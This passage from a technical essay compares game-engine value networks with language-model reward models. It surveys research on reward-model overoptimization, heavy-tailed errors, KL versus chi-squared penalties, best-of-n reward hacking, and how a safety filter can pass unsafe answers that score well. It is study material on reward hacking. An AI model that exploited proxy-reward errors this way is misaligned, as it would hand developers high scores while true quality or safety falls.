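There is a good case for treating these errors as marginal. The ring attack exploits a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used since KataGo's release in 2019, even though many amateurs and professionals play and study with the program. An opponent needed a large amount of computing to find it. The 22 Go problems come from a book designed to require exact calculation. In the chess endings that Haque and colleagues tested, search removed nearly all of the stronger Leela network's mistakes.

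More search can also correct large errors in Go. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post, describes a new edition of KataGo's opening analysis for the 9x9 board, with about 70% more data than the last. Some positions changed from winning to losing, but all seemed to be relatively deep in the book. Most lines rated as draws stayed draws, and according to the post, no major opening line is known to have been refuted by the extra search.

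This stability isn't independent confirmation, because KataGo produced both editions and could have made the same error in each. The reversals are more informative. They occurred mostly in deep lines, which tend to receive less search, so they resembled the errors in Leela's chess endings. The ring positions show that a low rate of such reversals in ordinary play doesn't establish how well an engine will do against an opponent who chooses the positions.

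## Do reward models have errors of the same shape?

Developers of language models also select outputs by a learned score, which comes from a reward model, but no opponent replies to the output they select. They usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

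1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the scale has no ceiling. A difference between two scores is a difference in log-odds, which makes reward scores more like centipawns than like a value network's output.

Developers can use the scores for best-of-n or for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. To compare the two methods, they need a measure of how far each has moved the model from its starting point.

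### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization, then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n it depends only on n. Suppose we rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer has a rank u that is uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of n has the density n × u^(n−1). Putting these into the definition gives

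KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ten candidates come to 1.4 nats, 1,000 to 5.9 and 60,000 to 10.0.

### The true reward rises and then falls

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true value. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

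It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward set to 0 at the start, these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

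The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 candidates, and it would take about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Overoptimization by best-of-n can therefore be slow. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they lost less. A larger language model gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

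Gao and colleagues relate the two terms to the Goodhart effects. If true rewards and errors were independent and normal, both the proxy score and the gold reward would rise roughly in proportion to d, but the gold reward would rise more slowly. They attribute this difference in slope to the regressional effect. They expect the β term to come mostly from the extremal effect, which occurs when optimization leads to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

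This is their interpretation of a curve. They didn't sort the failed answers by cause, and they noted that errors with a different distribution could also produce the fall. Developers could check the interpretation by collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy at k evenly spaced stages of reinforcement learning. The formula predicts a gain of βd × ln k, with the α term unchanged, if α and β stay the same at each stage, which they didn't test.

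The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits their results too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

### What do the tails of reward scores look like?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (word fragments). They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

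One of their tools was a probability plot, which sets the sorted scores against those expected from a reference distribution, such as the normal. A good fit gives a straight line, and a heavier tail bends away from it at the top. The other was the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest values and averages the logarithm of their ratio to the next largest:

H = (1/k) × Σ ln(x_i / x_(k+1))

If the tail falls as 1/x^a, H settles near 1/a. With a light tail it keeps drifting.

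The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the text that Llama wrote. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier was weak evidence of a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would mean a tail falling as 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. The Hill estimator is also poorly suited to reward models because adding a constant to every score changes the estimate, although it changes nothing about the model.

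Random samples of this size give little information about events rarer than one in 10,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high scores directly, using gradients to decide which tokens to replace. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never have written it, since the logarithm of its probability was −1,340. A model that gave this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n with 1.7 million answers would be the same distance from the original and would raise the average score by about five standard deviations if scores are normal.

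They conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails. This is only indirect evidence about the errors. If errors are independent of true rewards, light-tailed scores imply that overestimates are light-tailed too, because nothing would systematically cancel the large ones. Without independence, this doesn't follow, since a nonsensical text with a true reward of −100 and a score of 0 has an error of +100 but an ordinary-looking score.

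### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy tails

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from the initial model, to keep it near the answers on which the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

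If scores have a heavy tail, a small KL divergence allows an arbitrarily large score. Kwa and colleagues prove this by taking all answers that score above t and raising their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

where P(U > t) is the original probability of such a score. Take c = 10 and a tail that falls as 1/x³. With t = 1,000, the cost is about 0.15 nats, and with t = 1,000,000 it is about 0.0003. If the tail falls as e^(−x) instead, the cost is about 10 nats in both cases. The rarity of the answers then grows fast enough to offset the smaller probability they receive.

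In the heavy-tailed case, the model answers as before nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. Its average true reward hardly changes, as long as true rewards have light tails. The proof doesn't assume that errors are independent of true rewards. It shows only that such a model exists, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training produces it depends on the details. A value network couldn't fail in this way, because its output is bounded and the failure requires an unbounded reward.

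### Does the fall prove that errors depend on quality?

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. But the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality depend on each other. Two other explanations they mention are that OpenAI's reward models have heavy-tailed errors and that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models.

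The inference has a gap because the theorems describe only limits, and the true value can fall before reaching its limit. In the earlier example where 1% of errors lay between 10 and 1,000, the errors were independent and formally light-tailed, but the true value still dropped to about zero before recovering.

A stronger condition closes the gap. Suppose the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal, exponential and uniform errors. Let f be that density, and compare a good candidate worth v₂ with a worse one worth v₁. An estimate of u favours the good candidate by the factor

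f(u − v₂) / f(u − v₁)

When ln f is concave, this factor never falls as u rises, so neither a higher estimate nor a larger n in best-of-n lowers the expected true value. This holds for any distribution of true values, as long as errors are independent of them. If the expected true value does fall, either the errors depend on the true values or ln f is not concave, which is the case for every heavy-tailed error density.

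We can separate these two by checking whether the true reward falls below its starting level. The proof given earlier shows that independent errors never cause this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran a suitable test in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and picked the best of 8,192 according to each of four reward models. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers, compared with picking one answer at random.

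| Language model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, selection did worse than chance for every language model. All four shortfalls are more than twice their standard error, and Mistral-7B's is about six times. OASST's errors must therefore depend on quality.

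OASST is an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and Kwa and colleagues describe the smaller of their two models the same way. So it seems that a reward model with roughly normal scores can still make selection worse than chance. The match isn't exact, because one test used random tokens and the other used answers to maths problems. But even when the error has a light tail, selection can do worse than chance if the error depends on whether the answer is right, as in the earlier example where wrong answers had more widely spread scores.

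ArmoRM showed the opposite pattern on one problem that Huang and colleagues examined. Its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough candidates, best-of-n will always answer that problem correctly, even though ArmoRM's scores contain errors.

### A guarantee that allows dependence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation r above zero over the original model's answers. They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

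χ² = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

If we measure each gain in standard deviations under the original model, their theorem is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. If proxy scores are normal and r is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations with 10 candidates. Beyond about 60 candidates it guarantees no gain, because √(n/2) grows much faster than the highest of n normal scores. This is a worst-case bound. If the errors were independent and normal, the true reward would keep rising with n.

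Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when optimization makes a rare answer more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to χ². For the construction that defeats a KL penalty, χ² grows in proportion to t instead of shrinking when the tail falls as 1/x³. It would still shrink for tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, but the theorem requires finite variance, so it doesn't cover them.

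In language models, the measured advantage of the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty is small. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the source of true reward, and the original language model scored 16.37. Training on the proxy with no penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL (standard deviation 0.27) and 16.94 for chi-squared (standard deviation 0.07). Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them is within the spread of the runs. The researchers left out the usual comparison with a model trained on the true reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit the larger reward model too.

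### Best-of-n since 2025

Huang and colleagues show how an accurate reward model can still fail under best-of-n. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers. The reward model could score every answer correctly except one in n, where it is off by ε√n. Best-of-n is likely to draw such an answer and, if the error is an overestimate, to select it. The possible loss therefore grows with √n, even though ε stays the same. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this error could be 0.1 with 100 candidates and 1 with 10,000. We can therefore infer little about selection from a small average error unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

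Their alternative uses chi-squared divergence. It sets a cut-off and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. This limits how much more likely any single answer can become, and the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. With OASST and Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With ArmoRM it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from ordinary best-of-n, so its caution gives up some of the gain when the reward model is good.

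Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the best n instead. They state that, for any bounded true reward, the average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If that were true, developers could find the peak from a sample of answers with known true rewards. But the claim needs the further condition that the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. In the earlier example with 1% of errors at exactly 100, the average rose, fell and rose again, and bounding the true values wouldn't change this. A developer who stopped at the first peak would have missed the later improvement.

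Khalaf and colleagues also tested how little disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is enough to do harm. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With only the top 5% reversed, picking a candidate at random, with higher scores more likely to be chosen, beat best-of-n by 10% from about 50 candidates onwards. In this set-up, the failure depends on where the errors lie in the ranking and can occur without extreme scores.

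The most recent repeat of Gao's experiment is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and its proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew slowly, roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the paper's theoretical model, 500 times as many comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain by less than 40%. For the smallest proxy, however, the data are consistent with both √(ln M) and ln M.

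Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing among independent normal values using noisy comparisons. This describes the height of the peak in gold reward well, but not the fall after it. The proxy in their proof is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so an option's gold reward equals its proxy score on average, and optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the gold reward. This proxy corresponds to the perfectly trained value network, which has no optimizer's curse on its training distribution. When optimizing a trained proxy lowers the gold reward, the cause must be the ways that proxy differs from this ideal.

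*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. Its method uses a version of the Hill estimator to adjust how cautiously it selects an answer for each prompt. Scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1. A value network that rates most of a winning player's positions above 0.95 would count as heavy-tailed in this sense even if every rating were correct.

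Adding a filter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that discards answers a learned filter classifies as unsafe, then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. The filter passes some unsafe answers by mistake, which are the counterpart of false wins, and if these tend to score well, the second step selects for them.

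### The two evaluators side by side

The tail measurements for games and for language models can't be compared directly. Fluri and colleagues measured differences between two of Leela's ratings that should have agreed, while Kwa and colleagues measured single scores, and most of the spread in those scores may reflect real differences in quality. The two studies also use different scales, and changing the scale can change whether a tail counts as heavy. A fair comparison would need the same reward model to score pairs of answers that must be equally good.

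The clearer difference is that game search usually checks an overestimated move against the opponent's best reply before choosing it, while best-of-n gives the user the highest-scoring answer without any further check.

| | Value network in chess or Go | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | From −1 to 1, so no overestimate exceeds 2 | No fixed limits, and only differences between scores have a meaning |
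| Source of truth | The rules of the game, with exact values in tablebases and solved games | Human judgment, for which experiments often substitute a larger reward model or questions with checkable answers |
| Measured tail | Differences between Leela's paired ratings fall off more slowly than an exponential | Scores look roughly normal in two open models, but nobody has measured the errors directly |
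| Shared error | Positions in one search share stones or pawns, and sometimes the same mistake | Answers can share a feature that the model overrates, such as length |
| Does an opponent's reply test an overestimate? | Yes, unless the evaluator also misjudges the positions after the reply | No |
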